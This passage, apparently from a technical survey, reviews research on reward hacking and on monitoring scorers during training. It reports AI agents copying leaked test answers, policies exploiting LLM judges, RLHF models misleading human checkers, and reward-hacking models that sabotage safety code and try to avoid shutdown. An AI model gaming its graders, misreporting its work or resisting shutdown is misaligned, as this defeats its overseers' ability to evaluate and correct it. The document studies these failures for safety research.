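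The odds ratio is the odds that a successful answer in the first 60 steps uses the shortcut, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio of 0.53 means the odds were about half as high among successful answers. Within each dataset, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. According to the paper, this is because training for real quality also reinforces features that tend to accompany good answers, so the policy reaches the shortcut sooner when it is one of those features.

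Six runs are too few to establish a rule, and the ratio is sensitive to how it is measured. When it is calculated over the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, it rises from 0.86 to 1.01 for structure on VerInstruct and falls from 0.91 to 0.78 for words on HealthBench. This reverses the order of the two runs, although hacking began 210 steps earlier in the HealthBench run. The size of the bonus also affects when hacking begins. For words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5, and step 70 with 1.0.

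No hacking appeared for tone on VerInstruct or for structure on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in the policy's answers for it to discover the bonus before training ended. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy exploits a loophole only if its answers already trigger it often enough. Hacking might have appeared in a longer run.

Once hacking began, it could spread quickly. For words on HealthBench, shortcut prevalence rose from 20% to 60% between steps 93 and 111. A developer who checked every 25 steps could miss the whole transition. Structure on VerInstruct was harder for the small model to produce, and its rise from 20% to 30% took about 140 steps.

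Whether the damage was visible also depended on the capability test. On a test of following instructions, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 23.7, while the policy trained without the bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by an LLM, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. The researchers suggest that self-praise may have raised its score from that LLM judge too.

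The paper also tests an AI agent that searches training logs for when hacking begins. The agent sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall training scores, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut might be, measures how common it is at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version of the agent detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps. It cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed hacking in three of the six runs.

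The published comparison covers only the six runs with hacking, so it does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run. The agent also worked after training had finished, so it could use late answers, in which the shortcut was obvious, to interpret earlier ones. Detecting the onset during training is harder. The agent sometimes gave the wrong explanation. In one self-praise run, a version of the agent missed the onset by only one step but described the problem as a formatting template.

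### When the grading system fails

A score can also rise because something around the judge has broken. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field study by Vansh Wahi, describes systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps changes that do not lower the score.

One early system was meant to improve a judge of code quality. On a five-point scale, the judge's ratings differed from the reference ratings by an average of 0.96 points. The optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge responded with prose that the grading program could not read, so the program silently recorded a 3 for every rating. Because a constant 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the measured error fell to 0.92, and the system selected the empty rubric as the best version. Only a human audit caught the fault,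 though a count of unreadable verdicts would have revealed it immediately.

In another case, agents analysing contracts passed all 47 test cases because they had found saved results from earlier tests in their working folders and copied the expected answers. Without access to files, the same agents passed 68.1%. The 95% interval for that rate is about 54% to 80%, so chance cannot explain the difference. Across six test suites, agents that could read the answers scored 100%, while runs without the answers scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

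A faulty test case exposed the copying. Its answer key required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation, which no honest analysis would do, yet the agents passed it. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately. Because an honest agent should fail them, a perfect score triggers a search for leaked answers. These *canary* cases can detect leaks by routes nobody anticipated, although an agent could avoid detection by failing them on purpose.

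Canaries do not detect an agent that merely learns what the judge rewards. In one suite, the optimiser made the agent fill its explanations with vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but a separate measure of correct findings showed that the agent had become no better at finding defects.

Wahi's system also warns when the training score rises but the held-out score does not. Most of the suites are too small for this to work well. The ten suites had 9 to 100 cases, most fewer than 20, and a typical held-out set had four to eight, so one case could move the held-out score by 12 to 25 points. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the study's one defensible sign of generalisation, but 10.5 points is only two cases. All the systems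 used one model family, and Wahi ran each test only once, so the study shows that these failures happen but not how often.

### Measuring change is not measuring the goal

Drift measures compare a model's current answers with its original ones and require no judgement of quality. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine four of them into a Goal Drift Index for models that repeatedly revise their own work:

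| Component | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Distance between numerical representations of the two answers | 0.38 |
| Distribution | Distance between the recent set of such representations and the original set | 0.29 |
| Structure | Relative change in features such as length, lists and code blocks | 0.21 |
| Vocabulary | Difference in word frequencies | 0.12 |

Each component ranges roughly from 0 (no change) to 1 (a large change), and the system stops if the weighted total exceeds 0.44.

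None of these components measures whether a revision serves the goal. Suppose a revision changes "this drug is safe in pregnancy" to "this drug is not safe in pregnancy". The distances in meaning and vocabulary are the same whether the revision corrects a dangerous error or introduces one. Sahoo and colleagues used human labels to set the weights and the threshold, but the labels recorded whether an answer had drifted substantially, not whether it had become worse.

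Their results fit this interpretation. They had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 63 tasks in each of three areas for up to 20 cycles. In programming, average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795, with an average drift of 0.320 and no violations of the researchers' rules for acceptable answers. On questions that test truthfulness, quality rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, and there were 170 violations, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence. Yet the average drift was 0.354, still well below the threshold. The two areas' average drifts differed by only 0.034, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.12 between tasks within each area.

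Some violations may have coincided with high drift in individual answers, which the averages would hide, but the separate rule checks identified the violations. The study also had no comparison run without monitoring, so it cannot show that the index kept the model aligned. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not reveal misalignment already present in the original model. A sudden rise in drift is a useful reason to collect human labels, but low drift is weak evidence that the model is still pursuing the goal.

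### When metrics and expert impressions disagree

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

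Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour felt slightly off. No release evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy, and the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it, because some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to choose between the positive metrics and the testers' impressions, and it released the model.

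The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement about the rollback, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

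The user test was a poor check on the new reward because both included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that learned to please users in the moment could do well on both. The expert testers used a different standard.

One launch is not enough to tell how often such impressions are right, and vague unease is hard to weigh against a favourable metric. A developer can make the comparison easier by asking testers to describe what seems wrong, then having people count how often it occurs in answers from the old and new versions. By the formula above, about 60 labelled answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flattering answers from 10% to 30%.

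## Keeping the scorer fixed or updating it

When monitoring shows that the policy has begun to exploit the scorer, the developer can either stop training or change the scorer and continue. In some methods the model grades its own answers, so the scorer changes every round anyway.

| Scorer | Comparability | Cost | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed throughout | Scores from all checkpoints are comparable | Labels needed once | The policy can exploit the same errors for the whole run |
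| Refreshed with new human or expert labels | Older outputs need rescoring | New labels at every update | Updates can remove errors the policy has found, but may leave or add others |
| The model itself | Every round has a different judge | No outside labels | Errors in one round can corrupt the judge for the next |

### When the model is its own judge

In self-rewarding training, a language model writes several answers to each question, judges them, and trains on the resulting preferences. The updated model then judges the next round of answers, so an update that makes its answers worse can also make its judgement worse.

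Zhu and colleagues isolated this effect with a frozen-judge control. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions for three iterations and deliberately flipped some of its correct verdicts in the first iteration. Two branches shared the same starting model, answers, corrupted labels and first update. After that, the current model judged the answers in one branch, and a saved copy of the original model judged them in the other. Both branches kept training on fresh answers, with no more flipped labels.

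The table shows how far answer quality, measured by GPT-5's verdicts, fell between the first and third iterations:

| First-round labels agreeing with GPT-5 | Further fall, self-grading | Further fall, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | 1.6 points | at most 0.1 |
| 76.3% | 7.2 points | at most 0.1 |
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 |
| 67.8% | 9.2 points | 0.4 |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 |

At 72.1% agreement, the shared first update lowered quality by only about half a point. Nearly all of the decline came later, and only in the branch where the judge changed. With the worst labels, the first update lowered quality from 89.9% to about 60%. Quality then fell to 11.6% under self-grading, but only to about 54% with the frozen judge.

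This is strong evidence that fixing the judge stops an early mistake from compounding, but weaker evidence that a fixed judge is safe to optimise against. The frozen judge was the undamaged original, whose verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time at the start, so the model in that branch trained on fairly good labels again from the second iteration. Three iterations may also be too few for a policy to find the judge's lasting errors.

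The reference is another model, GPT-5, so the experiment cannot detect errors that GPT-5 shares with the judge. In a related test, replacing GPT-5 with a small safety classifier as the final evaluator changed measured quality by at most one point. The result is therefore less likely to be due to a quirk of GPT-5, but this does not show what people would have thought of the answers.

Self-grading can work. Without flipped labels, the same model improved from 89.9% to 92.2%, but the smaller Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4% without any interference. Zhu and colleagues also altered the training questions to make the model's self-assessment less reliable. Quality fell by similar amounts in the first iteration with either kind of judge, but then kept falling only under self-grading.

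Slowing the judge's drift, rather than freezing the judge, may be enough in some cases. In one of these tests, on Qwen-2.5-7B, a self-grading policy finished at 81.7% when the researchers weakened the part of each update that would have changed its verdicts on 16 sample answers. The policy with a frozen judge finished at 79.4%.

*Prism* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a model that produces mixed text and images. When the judge was trained along with the model, 70.59% of the outputs contained no image by the end of the run, compared with none when the judge was frozen. The co-trained judge had passed a high share of outputs earlier in the run.

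### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a weak starting model. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. They bound the chance that the final model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

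[1 / (γδ√n)] · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here n is the number of samples per round and T is the number of rounds. κ₀ is the average of one divided by the probability the starting model gives its most likely answer, so it is larger when that model is less sure. c is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its top two answers. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, so the starting model's lack of confidence soon has little effect.

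The bound concerns how confident the model becomes, not whether its answers are correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the ideal update squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The wrong answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This counts as success by the theorem's standard because the model has become almost certain of its initially most likely answer.

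The proof also assumes that the model can represent the ideal result of an update, and that c and γ stay above zero in every round. The second assumption already assumes some of the stability that the theorem is meant to explain. The collapses that Zhu and colleagues observed do not contradict the theorem, because their judge gave explicit verdicts instead of using log-probabilities. Together, the two papers suggest that self-rewarding helps when the model's preferences are already mostly right, and otherwise can entrench its mistakes.

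### When the policy outgrows a fixed scorer

The main argument against a fixed scorer is that it may stop distinguishing between the policy's answers as they improve. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write difficult tasks and another to solve them, with a reward model judging the solutions. When they froze the reward model instead of updating it, the solver kept pace with the full system for three iterations and then levelled off. It finished 1.66 points lower on benchmarks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones. Language models grade the open-ended benchmarks, so part of the larger gap could reflect preferences they share with the updated reward model.

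The judge in the full system did not learn from its own scores. Chu and colleagues gave it pairs of answers in which they expected one to be better because of how it was produced:

- The solver's answer should beat the task-writer's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

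They checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. It preferred the solver's answer in 87.9% of decided comparisons at first and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer only 21.1% of the time in the first iteration, but 70% to 80% of the time later. Most of the early labels favouring the assembled answer were therefore wrong by Claude's judgement. A scorer can improve without human labels if it has another source of information, but the developer has to check that source too.

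A stronger fixed scorer may also postpone the plateau. *RecurSE* (2026) trains a judge and uses a second model to check its reasoning. When the checker was a frozen copy of the starting model, the judge levelled off at 62.7% on a difficult test. With a larger frozen checker, it reached 73.1%. However, it scored 79.8% on HealthBench, compared with 85.9% for a judge whose checker improved with it.

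### Retraining a reward model on the policy's answers

Collecting new labels on the policy's current answers lets a reward model learn about mistakes that were rare or absent at the start. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of those answers in place of human raters. The researchers then trained a new, much smaller reward model on the labels.

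In the first round, the reference score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats, and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive reference scores even at high KL divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, though, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues' formula for refreshed scorers does not predict this plateau.

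Reward models trained on the labels from every round did better than those trained only on the latest labels or on a sample of the same size. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also safer, because policies that continued from an overoptimised checkpoint often failed to recover, even though the scorer had improved.

Gauthier and colleagues give a theoretical reason why retraining may not be enough. The policy's answers become the reward model's training data, so they affect future scores as well as earning current ones. If the policy took this into account, it would maximise

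effective reward = current score + the answer's effect on future scores

If the reward model overrates an answer, retraining should lower that answer's score once people label it correctly. A policy trained to account for retraining would therefore have less incentive to produce the answer. Standard training ignores this effect, so the policy favors overrated answers, and the next reward model learns mainly from those. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting decline *alignment collapse*. In their simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent people's true preferences, and enlarging it could make ordinary retraining work much better.

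The correction, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the missing term to the score. Computing the exact term takes too much computation for a large model, so the practical method compares the last two versions of the reward model. In its simplest form, if retraining lowered an answer's score from 8 to 6, the correction is −2 times a chosen weight. This lowers the policy's reward for answers whose scores are already falling.

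They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter policy, with another language model supplying the preferences and a third comparing the results on 817 questions. A version that could consult the preference model when choosing answers beat ordinary retraining, which lacked that information, by 440 wins to 256, with 121 ties. The practical version, which developers could actually use, won 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The evidence for it is weak, because its one-sided p-value of 0.029 would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test. The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss has a single best solution, which is not generally true of neural networks.

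### A protocol for stopping and updating

Ye and Benton tested a procedure for cases where experts can judge answers well but cannot grade enough of them to train a model directly. Besides the short stories by Qwen3-8B, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for alignment experiments. In each case, the scorer started as the same model as the policy, with a grading prompt. A stronger Claude model took the expert's role, writing a detailed critique and giving a score out of 100.

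The version that updates the scorer by prompting works as follows:

1. **Collect feedback.** The current policy writes new answers, and the expert critiques and scores some of them.
2. **Update the scorer.** A language model turns the critiques into 10 or 20 candidate grading prompts, for example by writing rubrics. The developer keeps the three with the highest advantage correlation with the expert and averages their scores.
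3. **Optimise.** The policy trains against this scorer for 50 steps.
4. **Check.** The expert grades about 100 new answers.
5. **Resume or stop.** If the expert's average score has not fallen by more than one standard deviation, training continues with the same scorer. If it has, the developer stops and returns to the first step.

The fine-tuning version starts by training the scorer on thousands of the expert's critiques and scores. Every few hundred steps, policy training pauses while the expert grades new answers and the scorer trains on those too. These updates follow a fixed schedule because the fine-tuned scorers were generally harder to overoptimise.

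To measure success, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This raised the expert's rating by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then calculated how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered:

| Scorer | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by prompting | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
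| Updated by fine-tuning | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For stories, 8% is about 3 points and 35% is about 14. For plans, prompting the scorer did no better than leaving it unchanged. The unchanged scorer's results also depended on expert checks, since Ye and Benton used the last checkpoint before the expert's score began to fall.

Prompting used few expert grades for feedback, and most of the budget went to choosing between scorers and checking for overoptimisation. Later rubric updates added little because the new prompts generally agreed with the expert less than the first prompts had before training.

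Fine-tuning worked much better when the scorer was trained with the help of written critiques. When the scorer was trained only on the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps of every update, even with as many graded answers as the most successful version. A scorer trained with the help of critiques but without the expert's scores did as well as one that used both, so people who find it hard to score consistently could still provide useful labels by writing critiques.

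Ye and Benton check often because they found overoptimisation hard to reverse. Updating the scorer changes which answers earn reward, but the policy keeps the behaviour it has already learned. If it writes nearly all its stories in the same bad style, the new scorer has few better ones to reinforce.

Restarting training with an updated scorer may work better than repairing the existing policy. When Ye and Benton trained new story-writing policies from scratch, using the scorers from the second and third iterations recovered the whole gain without further updates. Using the scorer from the first iteration, which was based only on the starting policy's answers, did not. A developer could therefore use one run to find and correct the scorer's mistakes, then keep the improved scorer fixed for a new run. This keeps scores comparable throughout the final run, though the new policy may still exploit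 different mistakes.

Ye and Benton measured the savings using labels from a language model, which is faster and probably more consistent than human experts. They tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, so the percentages are rough.

### Keeping scores comparable after an update

A developer who updates the scorer should save each checkpoint's answers to a fixed set of prompts and score them with both the old and new versions. Suppose the developer updates the scorer after checkpoint B and then trains checkpoint C:

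| Checkpoint | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Both scorers rate C above B, but comparing B's original score of 0.70 with C's new score of 0.66 would suggest that the policy got worse. Under the new scorer, the gain from A to B is 0.03 instead of 0.10, which suggests that much of the original gain came from scorer errors that the update removed. No constant adjustment could convert old scores into new ones, because the update lowered A's score by 0.05 and B's by 0.12.

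The prompts used to compare two versions of the scorer should not be among those used to update it, because the updated version may grade answers to those prompts more accurately than it grades others. The developer also needs human labels on some of the same answers to tell which version is closer to the goal when the two disagree.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues built rescoring into the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system in which AI agents repeatedly rewrite their own code. Evaluators stay fixed between checkpoints. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The system then erases the old evaluator's scores and gradually regrades earlier agents. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking.

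Rescoring can take a lot of computation. If a system made 1,000 evaluations and regraded all the earlier ones after each new one, it would need about 500,000 extra evaluations. Iacob and colleagues instead regrade only at checkpoints and double the gap between them each time, which limits the extra evaluations in this example to about 1,000. The fixed examples keep the evaluator from drifting, but Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these examples also limit what it can measure.

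## Telling whether the model learned the goal or the scorer

Even when the score and the reference measure rise together, the developer does not know what the model has learned. Suppose an LLM judge has trained a model to answer medical questions, and the model now cites a clinical guideline in nearly every answer. There are at least three explanations:

- **Goal.** The model is trying to give accurate advice, and guidelines help.
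- **Habit.** Answers with citations scored well, so training made citations more common, whether or not they help.
- **Scorer.** The model represents the judge, expects it to favour citations, and cites guidelines to satisfy it.

If the best answer to every training prompt contains a citation, all three produce the same text and receive the same scores, so the scores do not distinguish them. A real model may also combine the three, for example by pursuing the goal on easy questions and relying on habit on hard ones.

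### Tests that separate the explanations

To tell whether the model learned the goal or the scorer, the developer needs prompts on which the two would lead to different behaviour. One kind of test changes what a good answer looks like. Another keeps the task the same and changes what the model believes about the scorer.

| Test | Goal | Habit | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question that no guideline covers | Gives no citation | Cites something anyway | Cites if it expects the judge to be fooled |
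| Mention that the grading program counts citations without reading them | Little change | Little change | More citations, including false ones |
| Mention that nobody will grade the answer | Little change | Little change | May put in less effort |

Suppose the developer asks 200 questions with the remark about counting citations and 200 without it. If the rate of false citations is 5% without the remark and 6% with it, the difference is well within sampling error. If the rate rises to 40% with the remark, the model is using information about the scorer, because a fixed habit of citing would produce about the same rate in both sets.

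The remark must not sound like a request, because a helpful model might add citations simply to comply. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a model that suspects a test may ignore the hint, and a model that pursues something other than reward may have no reason to act on it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that aim to be selected for deployment, even if that means giving up reward. It distinguishes them from models that follow rote patterns, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty test cases.

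*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable shortcuts to coding and command-line tasks, so that a program can identify cheating without a person or an LLM judge. The prompts vary in how much they reveal about the shortcut, which shows whether a warning prevents only the cheating it describes or also cheating that nobody anticipated.

### Why a model might report what the evaluator would believe

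In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue that training on answers people can check may produce a model that imitates the checker. Their example is an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault with a camera. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out plans whose forecasts look good to people. A plan that tampers with the camera can look as good as one that stops a thief. The developers therefore train a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

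The argument has four premises.

**The predictor has information the evaluator cannot see.** If it forecasts a picture of the diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera, the tampering must be represented somewhere in its calculations. One objection is that a neural network may contain many messy rules of thumb and no clear fact to report. Christiano and colleagues use a simplified predictor, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and expect that a messier predictor would, if anything, make the problem harder. They also restrict the argument to plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The premise is most convincing when a model's own actions caused the problem, as when a coding agent has rewritten a test. It doesn't apply when the model is mistaken.

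**Developers can train only on answers they can label reliably.** They can label cases where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, but not cases where people would be fooled.

**Two reporters fit those labels equally well.** A *direct translator* puts the predictor's internal information into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. After undetectable tampering, however, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

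Mistakes in the labels can favour the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and make the same predictable mistake in 20 of them. The translator matches 980 labels, and the simulator matches all 1,000. Random mistakes would not give the simulator this advantage.

**Training may find the simulator.** This premise has the least support. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they consider it plausible at first sight that honesty would carry over from easy questions to hard ones. They reject the method because they want one that works in the worst case, so they show only that training could find the simulator and don't estimate how likely that is. A commenter on *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* objects that rewards strengthen particular computations inside a network, and is highly suspicious of the claim that only a perfect judge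 of honesty could train an honest reporter.

Better training data might rule out the simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get it and find a possible failure in each:

| Source of labels | What it adds | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool observers, and labels what really happened | Facts that the observers missed | The reporter infers whatever a very careful person could, and misses the rest |
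| AI assistants first improve people's understanding | Facts beyond current human knowledge | The predictor may learn things that the assistants cannot explain at an affordable cost |
| People adopt whichever model of the world predicts best | Knowledge closer to the predictor's | The new model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people cannot use it to label |

Developers could also change the training objective to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator may give the same reassuring answer regardless of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose a situation that fits the video, then describes it. Its answers would vary without being any more honest.

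These counterexamples show that the remedies offer no guarantee, but a partial remedy can still be useful. A developer can have experts write answers containing errors that the judge misses, label the answers correctly, and ask the trained model whether each one is right. A model that repeats the judge's verdicts will fail this test. A model that passes by detecting and reporting the errors might still imitate people on errors that the experts would miss.

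### Does training make reward the model's aim?

A human simulator calculates what a person would believe, which doesn't require it to have goals. A separate concern is that a model trained with reward will come to pursue reward itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, don't produce this outcome by default. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

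Turner argues that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot was not thinking about the button, the reward does not strengthen any thoughts about it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may have no reason to press it, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and the robot would then put away less rubbish.

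Training selects for models that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at genetic fitness.

There are good objections to applying this to language models:

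- A simple training algorithm can produce a model that does its own planning, and that planning could be directed at reward.
- A model trained on many tasks may find few strategies that help on all of them, and working out what the grader wants is one. Turner mentions this possibility but replies that training also selects for doing the rewarded tasks.
- Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may already be there for training to strengthen.

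Turner accepts the last point in a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. He argues that most observed reward hacking is finding unintended solutions, such as hard-coding the answers to software tests, which a model can do without valuing reward. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model that could edit its own reward function did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

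Turner also sets out what would prove him wrong. A model would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself. This behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that teach the model to maximise reward. A sentence such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" in the model's reasoning would not be enough, because it could be a loose way of saying "to do well" or an imitation of how AI systems talk in the training data.

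The opposite result would support Turner. If a model has learned that the scorer no longer rewards a habit but keeps the habit anyway, or if it passes up easy reward to finish the task, it was probably not aiming at the scorer. The difference matters because a habit tends to fail in the same situations, while a model that aims at the scorer can search for new weaknesses in it, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

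Turner's argument does not refute that of Christiano and colleagues, because a model could have learned to report what its evaluator would believe without wanting reward.

### Models that became better at convincing people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained models on questions about long passages (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS). People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and the researchers compared these judgements with the known answers.

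After RLHF, people approved more of the models' answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS. On APPS, the trained model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the tests people wrote for them. Nobody had trained the models to mislead, and a method that detects deliberately trained deception from a model's internal activity did not carry over to them.

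This is direct evidence that a human check can become less reliable during training, at least when people have little time. It does not show that the models intended to deceive anyone. Training rewards a persuasive style whenever people accept the answers, so a learned habit would explain the results as well as intent would. The same effect appears with AI graders in Liu and colleagues' work, where policies learned to mislead reasoning judges.

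### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Two studies from 2025 found that learning to reward hack, for example by exploiting faulty software tests, can lead a model to do harm in other settings too.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues, in *School of Reward Hacks*, collected over a thousand examples of harmless cheating that exploited flawed grading rules on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4.1, to imitate the examples. The models then cheated in new settings, preferred less knowledgeable graders, and wrote reward functions that gave themselves high rewards. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down, although the training examples included neither.

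The preference for a weak grader is hard to explain as a habit tied to one task, because the choice depends on who will grade the output. But these models were trained on demonstrations, which may have taught them to imitate an AI that cheats. Reinforcement learning could have different effects.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where cheating was possible. The researchers first told the model about ways to cheat on these tasks, through extra training documents or its prompt. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When it worked on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

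Three changes to training reduced the spread:

- The researchers prevented the model from cheating during training.
- They made its safety training more varied. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts alone made the model behave well in chats but left misbehaviour in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools.
- They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a method called *inoculation prompting*. This reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in over 99% of cases.

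The inoculation prompting result matters most here because models that cheated on the same tasks and earned reward for it behaved very differently elsewhere. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on how the prompt presents the rewarded behaviour. This supports Turner's view that reward does not determine a model's aims, but it also shows that a model can develop unwanted aims or roles alongside a rewarded habit. The model was primed with knowledge of the cheats, so the study does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

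Cheating can also spread without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen only an empty record.

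In another comparison, Vaid changed only whether a teammate's cheat was labelled as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, but most also copied it when it was labelled as rejected. If the agents had copied cheats only to pass the check, most should not have copied a rejected one. Imitation of teammates probably explains part of the behaviour, but the higher rate of copying for accepted cheats suggests that the check's verdict mattered too.

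### How often deployed models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks and has results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

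| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

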